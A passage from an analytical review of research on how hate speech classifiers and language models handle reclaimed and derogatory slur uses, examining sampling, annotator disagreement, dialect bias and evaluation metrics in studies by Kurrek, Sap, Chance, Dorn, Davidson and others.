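The 51.6% derogatory share depends on the mix of forums Kurrek and colleagues sampled, so it does not estimate how often people on Reddit use these slurs abusively. They decided against random sampling because it would have found too few reclaimed uses and objections to slurs, and instead drew on supportive, hostile and general forums. Suppose 20% of slur comments in supportive forums are derogatory and 90% in hostile ones. Taking equal numbers of comments from each would make the sample 55% derogatory, while taking three from supportive forums for every one from hostile forums would make it 37.5% derogatory.

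Saleem, one of the three researchers, later took random samples for a doctoral thesis, *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities* (2021). The samples covered nine slurs, with 100 posts per slur from each of Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, or 2,700 posts in all. The Reddit and Twitter posts were drawn at random from all posts containing the slur, while the 4chan posts came from two notoriously hostile boards. About 60% of the Reddit posts, 67% of the Twitter posts and 97% of the 4chan posts were derogatory.

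Given these figures, a perfect classifier would flag slur posts from 4chan about 1.6 times as often as slur posts from Reddit. Comparing the sites by conditioning only on the word would therefore not separate classifier bias from the difference in base rates.

The thesis combines the three sites in its results for each slur, but a rough comparison with the Slur-Corpus is still possible. Of 300 posts with the f-slur, 273 were derogatory. At least 173 of the 200 posts from the other two sites (86.5%) were derogatory, even if all 100 posts from 4chan were.

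| Slur | Derogatory in the Slur-Corpus | Derogatory in the random Reddit and Twitter posts |
|---|---|---|
| f-slur | 59% | at least 86.5% |
| t-slur | 59% | at least 76.5% |
| n-slur | 38% | at least 62.5% |

For every slur, the share of abusive uses is at least 17 percentage points lower in the curated corpus. Sampling probably explains much of the gap, but the random posts also include tweets, and a single annotator labelled them. Sexualised uses, many of them pornography titles, make up 30% of the tweets that Saleem counts as derogatory. A platform that permits pornography might not count these uses as abuse.

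Curation has an advantage for training a classifier. Every comment contains a slur, so the classifier can't use the presence of one to predict the label and has to learn from the other words.

### Telling the classifier where a comment came from

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, trained BERT classifiers on the Slur-Corpus to separate derogatory comments from all others. They trained on four-fifths of the comments, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every comment. One version received only the comment, and another also received the forum's name.

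| | Comment only | Comment and forum name |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Derogatory comments flagged | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Discussion, quotation and similar flagged | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Reclaimed uses flagged | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Homonyms flagged | 6.3% | 5.1% |

Even without the forum name, the classifier flagged only about 11% of all non-derogatory comments, whereas the 2019 classifiers flagged nearly every tweet with "n\*gga". This suggests that the text usually contains enough information to tell an insult from a harmless use. But the false positive rate for reclaimed uses was 47%, and there were too few of them to affect the overall figure much.

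Adding the forum name reduced the number of wrongly flagged reclaimed uses from about 261 to 219, and the classifier caught no fewer derogatory comments. The effect on the whole corpus was small, with 1,364 errors corrected and 1,067 new ones introduced. According to Saleem, most new false positives were in general forums such as pics and funny, while supportive forums had the most new misses.

This pattern makes sense if the classifier uses the forum to estimate how often the word is abusive. A slur in a gay forum is less likely to be an insult than the same slur elsewhere, and human readers use the same clue. But relying on the forum makes errors more likely when someone's behaviour is unusual for it, such as flagging a gay man who jokes with the f-slur in a general forum or missing abuse from a hostile visitor to a gay forum.

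### Labels made without the conversation

Some of the classifier's apparent misses were mistakes in the labels. Saleem reports that an expert with full access to the context relabelled 50 comments from each category of result. The expert disagreed with the original label on 30 of the 50 misses (comments labelled derogatory that the classifier did not flag), 6 of the 50 correctly flagged comments, 6 of the 50 wrongly flagged comments, and none of the 50 correctly left unflagged.

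Kurrek and colleagues had found the same problem in a forum where transgender people parody hostile remarks about themselves. They took 100 comments from the forum that annotators had labelled derogatory, read each comment's thread and the user's history, and changed 44 of the labels.

The expert's results suggest that context could lower the derogatory share of comments from about 52% to 43%. This rough estimate assumes that the four samples represent the whole corpus and that every disagreement was about whether the comment was derogatory. More than half of the drop depends on six comments in a sample of 50, so the true figure could be quite different.

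The relabelling also risks being circular. Saleem argues that an ambiguous comment is unlikely to be abusive if it comes from a forum that supports black people. An expert who reasons this way will tend to agree with a classifier that has learned the same rule, even where both are wrong. The whole conversation is better evidence than the forum's name, but the relabelling provided both.

Reclaimed uses were the hardest to label. Annotators agreed on 79% of all comments, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they initially disagreed on 68% of the comments eventually labelled reclaimed, compared with 9% of those labelled derogatory. Both annotators had chosen the reclaimed label for only about 177 of the 553 reclaimed uses. A false positive rate for reclaimed uses therefore depends mainly on decisions the three researchers made themselves.

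### Labels that vary with dialect

Labelling mistakes can hide a classifier's bias if they affect one group more often. Sap and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2017 Davidson dataset. They found that a tweet's African American English (AAE) score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.41 with "neither". These correlations could also reflect real differences between the tweets.

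Sap and colleagues also calculated false positive rates on tweets they had held back from training. The table shows how often each classifier put a tweet in a class that annotators had not chosen for it.

| Training data and class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

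For the broad classes, the AAE rate is five to six times as high. These are error rates, unlike the flag rates from the 2019 word-only study, but their accuracy depends on the labels, which may make the gap look smaller than it is.

The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset matched the labels on 94.3% of the AAE tweets, so at most 5.7% of the tweets were flagged as offensive but labelled otherwise. Since the false positive rate was 46.3%, at most 5.7 / 0.463 = 12.3% of the tweets had a label other than "offensive". Annotators had therefore labelled at least 87% of them offensive. If some of these were friendly tweets that annotators misread, the classifier probably misread them too, and its flags on them count as correct in the table.

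Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators misread AAE, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the dialect that the statistical model had assigned to the tweet, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from that dialect. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

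| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The differences are statistically significant except for the effect of dialect on whether a tweet offended the annotator. The tweets were the same, so the 9-to-12-point fall in the first column must come from what the annotators knew or what the researchers told them.

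The cause is harder to identify because workers in both informed groups read instructions saying that certain words, including "n\*gga", are harmless in AAE or when black people use them. Workers may simply have applied this rule. About three-quarters of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. The experiment is strong evidence that labels for AAE tweets are easy to change, but weaker evidence about which labels are right.

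### Asking members of the targeted groups

One remedy is to ask the people a slur targets. Chance and colleagues did this with 300 posts, 100 each for the f-slur, the n-slur in its various spellings, and "b\*tch". They recruited through organisations for black, queer and female AI researchers. Twenty-one people completed the task, six to nine for each word.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and allows missing answers:

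α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how often two annotators disagree about the same post and D_e is how often two answers would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the posts. If half of all answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", two shuffled answers differ about 50% of the time. If annotators differ on the same post 40% of the time, alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Chance and colleagues treat 0.8 as high agreement.

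Overall alpha was 0.15 for the f-slur, 0.06 for the n-slur and 0.21 for "b\*tch". In the yes-or-no example, an alpha of 0.06 would mean that annotators disagreed 47% of the time. The overall figures match the averages across the study's seven questions, of which three matter most for moderation:

| Word | Is the use derogatory? | Report it, if the author is a member of the group? | Report it, if the author is an outsider? |
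|---|---|---|---|
| f-slur | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| n-slur | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| "b\*tch" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Alpha can be low even when nearly everybody gives the same answer, so the −0.06 doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were guessing. If 95% of answers are "yes", randomly paired answers differ only 9.5% of the time, and annotators who disagree on 10% of pairs get an alpha of about −0.05. The annotators may have been nearly unanimous that outsiders' use of the n-slur should be reported.

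For the f-slur and the n-slur, annotators were less willing to report a post when they imagined a member of the group had written it. The same text can therefore have two labels, and a classifier given only the text can't match both. The imagined author made little difference when annotators considered a post derogatory. It mattered more when they saw the slur as an expression of pride, although the sample was too small for statistically significant results.

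Some disagreements came from differences in what annotators knew. When a tweet said that women "want a lemonade moment", one annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from personal history. A transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the f-slur because they thought it belonged more to gay men who aren't transgender, so being part of the broad LGBTQIA+ community doesn't settle whether someone is an insider for a particular slur.

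Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a real feature of these communities and that labels from members alone can't provide a reliable standard. Their sample supports the weaker claim that members can disagree a great deal, but it was small, highly educated and specialised in AI, and the annotators received no training, so agreement in the wider communities could be higher or lower.

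The study also can't provide the missing abuse rate, because the researchers selected posts to which Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave very high or very low scores for attacks on identity. Annotators judged the use derogatory in 58.5% of their answers, but that figure depends on the mix of posts selected. If 90% of the high-scoring posts and 25% of the low-scoring ones were derogatory, a sample with equal numbers of each would be 57.5% derogatory, however common high scores are on the platform. The selection also leaves out posts with middling scores, where annotators might agree even less.

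### Insiders and outsiders on the same posts

Chance and colleagues asked only group members, so they couldn't test whether outsiders would have labelled the posts differently. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues had made that comparison a year earlier, on a larger scale, in *ModelCitizens* (2025). Their dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups, including black people, Asians, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and women. For each post, three members of the group it mentions and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. In total, 828 people gave about 40,000 ratings.

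Members and outsiders labelled 27.5% of the posts differently. Suvarna and colleagues call it "amplified harm" when only outsiders see harm, and "missed harm" when only members do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asians, so replacing outsiders with members would not always make labels more lenient.

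Agreement in ModelCitizens ranged from an alpha of 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. These figures are well above the overall figures for the slur posts, but the two studies used different material. The ModelCitizens posts come from Toxigen, a collection of model-generated statements, and for 4,302 of them another model invented a surrounding conversation. The researchers selected posts that mention a group, whether or not they contain a slur. Because the statements are not real messages between friends, the dataset provides little evidence about reclaimed use.

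Suvarna and colleagues recommend members' labels as the standard. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B separately on three sets of labels and tested each version against members' judgements. The version trained on members' labels matched those judgements 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.3% for outsiders' labels and 74.9% for a majority vote of both groups. The test set has 669 posts, so the difference between members' labels and the majority vote is about two posts. Testing against members' judgements also favours the version trained on members' labels. If the test had used outsiders' labels, the version trained on them might well have come first.

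The argument for preferring group members' labels has to rest on their knowledge of community norms and on the greater hurt that insults aimed at the group cause them, rather than on accuracy. But the relevant community isn't always obvious. When a black man calls a woman "b\*tch", black annotators may know more about the dialect and women more about the harm. Christina Chance worked on both studies, and the later one casts doubt on members' labels as a gold standard, at least for reclaimed slurs.

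### The same flags under different labels

Suppose an audit uses 100 posts containing a slur from each of two new groups, E and F. Outsiders label 50 of each group's posts abusive and the other 50 harmless. In both groups, the classifier flags 45 of the posts labelled abusive and 15 of those labelled harmless. By these labels, each group has a flag rate given the word of 60%, an abuse rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 30%. The classifier therefore passes the word-only comparison, the comparison's assumption of equal abuse rates seems to hold, and a direct check of the errors shows no gap between the groups.

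Now members of group E relabel their own group's posts. They consider 30 of the 50 "abusive" posts friendly, and the classifier had flagged 27 of those 30. Group E then has 80 harmless posts, of which the classifier flagged 15 + 27 = 42, so the false positive rate for group E is 52.5%. The table compares this result with those from two other panels of members, while group F's labels stay the same.

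| Who labels group E's posts | Abusive | Harmless | Harmless and flagged | False positive rate | Gap to group F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 50 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| Members who call 30 more posts harmless | 20 | 80 | 42 | 52.5% | 22.5 points |
| Members who call 10 more posts harmless | 40 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 10 points |
| Members who call 10 more posts abusive | 60 | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | −12.5 points |

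The third row assumes the classifier had flagged 9 of the 10 relabelled posts, and the last row assumes it had flagged 8. The last row corresponds to missed harm and makes the classifier look harsher on group F. The classifier's flags do not change anywhere in the table.

A short formula gives the direction of the change. Suppose a group has H harmless posts and a false positive rate of f. If annotators move m posts from abusive to harmless, and the classifier had flagged a share q of them, the new rate is

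(f × H + q × m) / (H + m)

This is a weighted average of f and q, so the rate rises whenever q exceeds f. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels usually flags most of the posts that outsiders call abusive, which makes q large. Correcting amplified harm therefore tends to reveal false positives that were counted as true positives under the old labels.

If a group's members disagree with each other, an auditor can keep their individual answers instead of assigning each post to one class. A post that a third of annotators consider abusive then counts as two-thirds of a harmless post. If group E's members split evenly over the 30 disputed posts and agree with the outsiders about the rest, the false positive rate is (15 + 27/2) / (50 + 30/2) = 28.5 / 65, or about 44%. Reporting this figure alongside the results under each panel's labels would show readers how much of the gap depends on the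 disputed posts.

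## Language models tested on slurs: a 2026 audit and randomised posts

Group members may disagree about how a slur is used, but their labels still allow a stricter test than the word-only comparison. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts that group members had labelled for Chance and colleagues, with 100 posts containing each of the n-slur, the f-slur and "b\*tch". They looked separately at reclaimed and derogatory uses.

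Of the systems tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat are general-purpose language models. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, WildGuard, LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma are built for moderation. Perspective served as the older baseline. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Nine systems and 300 posts

The annotators had imagined that each post's author belonged to the targeted group and said whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang took the majority answer for each post, merged pride and camaraderie into "reclaimed", and counted "neither" as derogatory.

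This split is crude. Annotators also judged whether each use was derogatory, this time without assuming anything about the author. For the n-slur, they called the use reclaimed in 439 of 600 answers and derogatory in 276, so at least 115 times an annotator applied both labels to the same post.

The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation chose between the two labels directly. The other systems only report whether a text breaks a policy, so Chance and Chang treated a flag as "derogatory" and no flag as "reclaimed".

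They measured agreement with the majority label by Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that labelled about 65% of each kind of post correctly would have a kappa of about 0.30. For the n-slur, almost every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04, for Llama 3.

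About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt explained what reclaimed use is. Chance and Chang found no consistent difference between general-purpose models and moderation systems, though they had expected the general-purpose models to do better.

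WildGuard flagged 100% of the reclaimed posts. Because the posts are labelled, this is a false positive rate. Its accuracy was 37%, which implies that it also flagged about 90% of the derogatory posts. However, the posts are tweets, and WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check requests that people send to chatbots. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media, but it provides little evidence about how well WildGuard checks chatbot requests.

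LlamaGuard 3's policy should permit reclaimed use, but the model flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-slur and f-slur. The flag was nearly always for "hate", whether annotators had labelled the post reclaimed or derogatory.

### A higher F1 score without better judgement

ShieldGemma takes a written policy and a post as input and estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. Chance and Chang first gave it the standard hate speech policy, then added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

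F1 here measures how well a system finds reclaimed posts, and it depends heavily on the share of posts that are reclaimed. Call that share r. A system that ignores the text and calls a random share q of the posts reclaimed has an expected F1 of about

2rq / (r + q)

With r at 59%, labelling a random 36% of posts as reclaimed gives an F1 of 0.45, and labelling a random 70% gives 0.64. A system could therefore match ShieldGemma's whole improvement by flagging fewer posts at random, without using their text. If it never flagged anything, its F1 would be 0.74.

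ShieldGemma's probabilities suggest that much of the gain came from flagging fewer posts overall. The added statement lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of the posts were reclaimed, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so a general reduction corrected more labels than it made wrong. The reduction also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real insults.

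The drop was still twice as large for reclaimed posts, but this may not reflect better discrimination, because it wasn't larger for every slur. For the n-slur the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, and for "b\*tch" they were 0.02 and 0.05, so the f-slur posts must account for most of the difference.

Even there, the larger drop doesn't prove that ShieldGemma got better at telling the two uses apart. The same change in log odds moves probabilities near 1 less than those near the middle. Subtracting 0.6 from the log odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.35, but lowers 0.93 only to 0.88. If reclaimed posts started nearer the middle, they would fall further without any post changing its place in the ranking. Comparing AUC before and after the change would show whether ShieldGemma separates the two uses better, because AUC depends only on the ranking.

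For the generative models, the longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author was a group member. It raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations reused the prompt's vocabulary for both labels. For instance, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-slur was derogatory.

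The prompt changed the definitions and the assumed author together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The basic prompt also put the models at a disadvantage because it didn't tell them to assume that a group member was writing, as the annotators had. When a model labelled an ambiguous post derogatory, the label may have reflected a different assumption about the author.

### Whether base rates explain the ranking of slurs

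The systems did best on "b\*tch" and worst on the n-slur by accuracy, F1 and kappa. Chance and Chang see this as a sign that current systems interpret the language of black communities least well. But the share of reclaimed uses differs between the slurs, and all three measures depend on that share.

Chance and colleagues' counts of individual answers give a rough estimate of the share of each slur's uses that were reclaimed. The last column below shows how far annotators agreed on whether a use was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

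| Slur | Answers calling the use reclaimed | F1 from calling every post reclaimed | Annotators' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-slur | 73% | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| f-slur | 49% | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| "b\*tch" | 36% | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The shares for majority labels are probably further apart. If six annotators each independently called 73% of posts reclaimed, at least four of them would choose that label on 80% of posts, and 15% of posts would be tied.

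Differences in base rates alone could produce the accuracy ranking. Suppose a system labels a random 20% of posts as reclaimed, whatever the slur. With the shares in the table, it would be correct on about 36% of posts with the n-slur and 59% of posts with "b\*tch". It would look much worse on the n-slur only because it labels most posts as not reclaimed, while most uses of the n-slur are reclaimed.

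The F1 ranking is harder to attribute to base rates. A system with the same error rates on every slur would have its highest F1 on the n-slur, because F1 rises with the reclaimed share, which is highest for that slur. The systems had their lowest F1 there, so the difference in base rates makes their weakness on the n-slur look smaller than it is.

For kappa, let J be the share of reclaimed posts that a system calls reclaimed, minus the share of derogatory posts that it also calls reclaimed. If q is again the share of all posts it calls reclaimed, then

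κ = 2r(1 − r)J / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)]

Everything on the right except J is positive when both labels occur, so base rates can shrink kappa but can't make it negative. A system that correctly labels 70% of each kind of post has a kappa of 0.40 if half the posts are reclaimed, 0.34 if 73% are, and 0.19 if 90% are.

The negative values could still be due to chance. With 100 posts, kappa has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.1, so a value slightly below zero is hard to distinguish from zero. The systems were also all tested on the same posts, so several negative values are not independent evidence.

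The labels are a bigger problem. Two annotators disagreed about 40% of the time on whether a use of the n-slur was reclaimed, almost the same as the 39% expected if their answers were shuffled. If the majority label is close to random, no system can agree with it much better than chance. The slurs rank in the same order by the systems' agreement with the labels as by the annotators' agreement with each other, so the low kappas for the n-slur may reflect the labels as much as the systems.

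There is better evidence that some systems react strongly to the n-slur itself. Chance and colleagues report that Perspective gave every post containing it an identity attack score of at least 0.40, even though annotators considered most of the uses reclaimed.

The mix of sources also differs by slur. For "b\*tch", 65 of the 100 posts are from DynaHate, a dataset that includes text people wrote to fool a classifier, compared with 44 for the n-slur and 32 for the f-slur. The ranking of slurs may therefore partly reflect differences between sources. The audit can compare how systems handle the three slurs, but it can't show whether they treat two groups of authors differently, because the posts carry no information about who actually wrote them.

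### The same sentence from a different author

The imagined author affected members' answers most for the n-slur. Members wanted a moderation system to report the post in 24% of answers if the author was a group member and 54% if the author was an outsider. The figures were 29% and 56% for the f-slur, and 41% and 56% for "b\*tch".

Perspective can't make this distinction and in effect scored posts containing the n-slur as if outsiders had written them. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by 0.42 on average if the author was a member, and by 0.14 if the author was an outsider.

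In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested whether telling a language model about a post's author helps it detect harmful speech. They built the QueerReclaimLex dataset from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational ___ friendships are soooo important". They filled each blank with eight terms in turn, including "queer", "d\*ke" and "tr\*nny".

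Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the posts, with two assigned to each combination of template and slur. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. The text was the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumed author.

Every slur appears in the same templates, which separates the effect of the slur from the effect of the sentence. Dorn and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When the models were given only the text, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's harm scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models relied less on the slur when they were given more context.

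Dorn and colleagues conclude that the systems did worst on posts by group members, and worse still when the text itself made the author's membership clear, as in a sentence that says "us" about the group. They base this on F1, with harmful posts as the class to detect. But the share of harmful posts differs enormously between these sets:

| Posts | Harmful share | F1 from flagging every post | LLaMA 2's F1, text only |
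|---|---|---|---|
| Author assumed to be a member | 15.5% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Author assumed to be an outsider | 82.4% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Text shows the author is a member | about 3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The 3% is an inference. Every recall figure for the last set is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of its 464 posts were harmful. (Recall is the share of harmful posts that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.)

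LLaMA 2's highest F1, 0.65, is the least impressive of the three. About 82% of its flags on supposed outsiders' posts were correct, but random flagging would do as well because 82.4% of those posts are harmful. Its F1 of 0.11 on the last set, though very low, is nearly twice the score from flagging every post. These figures don't show that clear signs of membership made the systems perform worse.

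The errors were still serious. Given only the text, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 93% and a precision of 5% on the posts that clearly came from group members. That works out to wrongly flagging around 60% of the harmless posts.

Stating that the author was a member of the group didn't help LLaMA 2, whose precision went from 19% to 18%. Adding four worked examples, each with an explanation, raised its precision to 40% and lowered its recall from 90% to 78%, which means about 70% fewer false positives. The examples also reduced GPT-3.5's false positives by about 55%, while its recall fell from 97% to 90%. Mistral's false positives fell by about 70% too, but its recall fell from 65% to 28%, so it mostly became less likely to flag any post.

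These comparisons use the same posts and labels before and after, so base rates can't explain the change. They suggest that examples of how group members use a slur can teach a model more than the definitions in Chance and Chang's prompt did, although the two experiments used different models and posts.

The false positive rates come from a selected sample and don't describe posts by gender-queer people in general. Dorn and colleagues picked source tweets that looked non-derogatory but that the classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. Detoxify's errors on the templates are therefore partly a result of the selection. Perspective's may be too, since Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. An ordinary sample would include many reclaimed uses that classifiers handle correctly.

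### Drawing the author and the slur at random

Thomas Davidson, first author of the 2019 Twitter study, later removed the link between authors and words by using simulated posts. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), he showed these posts to language models that can read images and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. His companion paper, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), describes the design in detail.

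Each post looks like a screenshot from X and varies in six ways:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Slur or insult | none, "a\*\*h\*le", "b\*tch", "f\*ggot", "n\*gger", "n\*gga", "cr\*cker" |
| Other swearing | with or without "f\*cking" |
| Topic | sports, politics, entertainment, work, everyday life |
| Author | black woman, black man, white woman, white man, anonymous |
| Reply from another user | none, agreeing, disagreeing |
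| Likes | few or many |

Davidson wrote ten texts for each topic with help from GPT-4, leaving blanks for the slur and the swear word. Each kind of author has ten profiles. The profiles for named authors combine a computer-generated face with a first name that Americans associate with a race and gender. All the combinations make 210,000 posts.

Each participant read X's policy on hateful conduct and, in each of 15 random pairs of posts, chose the one more likely to violate it. Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. Because many features of the posts vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one by comparing averages.

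In the 2019 tweets, the two groups differed in how often they used "n\*gga" and in the words around it. Apparent authors are randomly assigned to the simulated posts. Each slur appears in one-seventh of the posts by each kind of author, with the same mix of topics, swearing and replies. A researcher can keep only the posts with "n\*gga" and compare black with white authors without the sentences differing too.

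Randomisation also solves the collider problem, in which selecting posts with a slur creates a link between the author's group and intent. Because a random draw decides whether the slur appears, selecting on it creates no such link.

In an invented example, a model picks 50% of the posts with "n\*gga" by black authors as the worse of the pair, and 65% of those by white authors. Among posts without a slur, it picks 33% of those by black authors and 30% of those by white authors. The 15-point gap for posts with the slur could reflect the norm that black people may use the word in ways white people may not. That norm doesn't apply to a post without a slur, such as a complaint about a baseball game, so the 3-point gap would be evidence of a bias against black authors.

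Randomisation makes the text equal across authors, but its meaning can still depend on who wrote it. The same sentence with "n\*gga" may be friendly from a black author and hostile from a white one, so the share of posts with the word that are abusive can still differ between groups. Someone has to decide how large that gap should be, and Davidson uses the participants' choices as the benchmark.

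By that measure, the larger and more advanced models made context-sensitive decisions that closely matched people's. Davidson also found "pervasive demographic and lexical biases", especially in smaller models, meaning that some models reacted to the author's identity or to particular words in ways that people did not. Prompting could make models more sensitive to context but couldn't eliminate these biases. Some models responded especially strongly to visual cues about identity.

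An earlier paper on GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that the model took the writer's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs. Its decisions resembled people's, particularly on who may use a reclaimed slur. A system that considers the writer's race can, in principle, avoid the main failure of keyword filters, which is treating every use of a word alike.

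A model can match the judgements of Davidson's participants and still be wrong. Davidson recruited American adults, including extra black and LGBT+ participants, but most participants judging a given slur would still not belong to the group it targets. If these outsiders misread a reclaimed use, a model that matches their judgements makes the same mistake. Chance and colleagues' annotators, who all belonged to the groups concerned, would have provided a different benchmark.

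### How much attention the slur takes

In the companion paper, Davidson measured effort instead of choices, recording how long people took to decide and how many tokens (small chunks of text) three reasoning models generated before answering.

People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts had the same slur, or both had none. That is some 40% of the median decision time. The models also worked harder on these pairs:

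| Model | Extra reasoning, in standard deviations | Extra reasoning, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.06 | about 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.15 | about 60% |
| Grok 4 | between 1.06 and 1.15 | about 280% |

When the slurs differed, the difference often seems to have decided the outcome quickly. When they were the same, Gemini's written reasoning usually included a statement that both posts broke the policy, followed by discussion of other features, including the author's identity, the topic and the number of likes. Holding the slur constant in the word-only comparison therefore removes one difference between posts, but may also lead a model to give more weight to the remaining features.

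That reasoning may not show how Gemini decided, as Davidson acknowledges. Longer reasoning also doesn't show which post a model favoured; only the choice data show that. The forced choice may exaggerate the role of minor features, since a model must pick one post even if it would rate both equally bad.

### Two experiments that point the other way

Models that take the author's identity into account can also harm the group this might protect. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, gave four open models the same utterances with different authors. The models were far more likely to call an utterance "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a black person.

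This doesn't contradict Davidson's results for large models. The utterances didn't test reclaimed slurs, where a black author should often get more leniency, and Davidson found more bias in smaller models. But it means a platform can't assume that telling a model who the author is will reduce false positives for black users. It could also increase them, depending on the model and the kind of post.

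Some models may hardly respond to context. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a test by Fasching and Lelkes with 1.3 million artificial sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that called the targeted group "great people". Other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment.

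Whether those flags were mistakes depends on the policy. An outsider who praises a group by its slur is still using the slur, and many members of the group would object. Fasching and Lelkes gave every system the same sentences, so they can show that the systems differ, but the sentences alone don't establish which system is right.

Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection because it would support surveillance. A platform could instead use the identities that authors choose to state in their profiles, but people who don't disclose theirs would benefit less.

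### From a model's response to a gap on a platform

A conjoint experiment gives every author the same word rate, so it can't show how large a gap in flag rates would be on a real platform. Suppose a model is twice as lenient towards black authors who use "n\*gga", flagging 30% of their posts with the word and 60% of white authors' posts with it. At the word rates in the 2019 tweets, flags on those posts would make up

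2.25% × 30% = 0.675% of black-aligned users' posts

0.15% × 60% = 0.09% of white-aligned users' posts

The first group would still get 7.5 times as many flags for the word. An experiment could correctly show that the model favours black authors even if a platform correctly reports that it flags them more often.

Davidson's forced choices can't provide the 30% and 60% in this calculation. The model must choose one post from every pair, even if both are harmless, so on average it chooses a post half the time, however strict or lenient it is. To estimate flag rates or false positive rates, researchers would have to show the model one post at a time and ask for a yes-or-no decision.

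The simulated posts also don't match the proportions on any platform. In them, white authors use "n\*gga" as often as black authors, and politics is as common as sports. If a model's response to the author varies by topic or by the rest of the sentence, the average over these posts may differ considerably from the average over real ones. Davidson wrote texts that could plausibly contain any of the slurs, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out sentences in which only a reclaimed use makes sense.

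An auditor with access to a platform's data could correct for some of this by weighting the simulated posts to match the real mix of authors, words and topics. But weighting can't add kinds of sentences the experiment never included, and the auditor would still need labels to decide which flags were mistakes.
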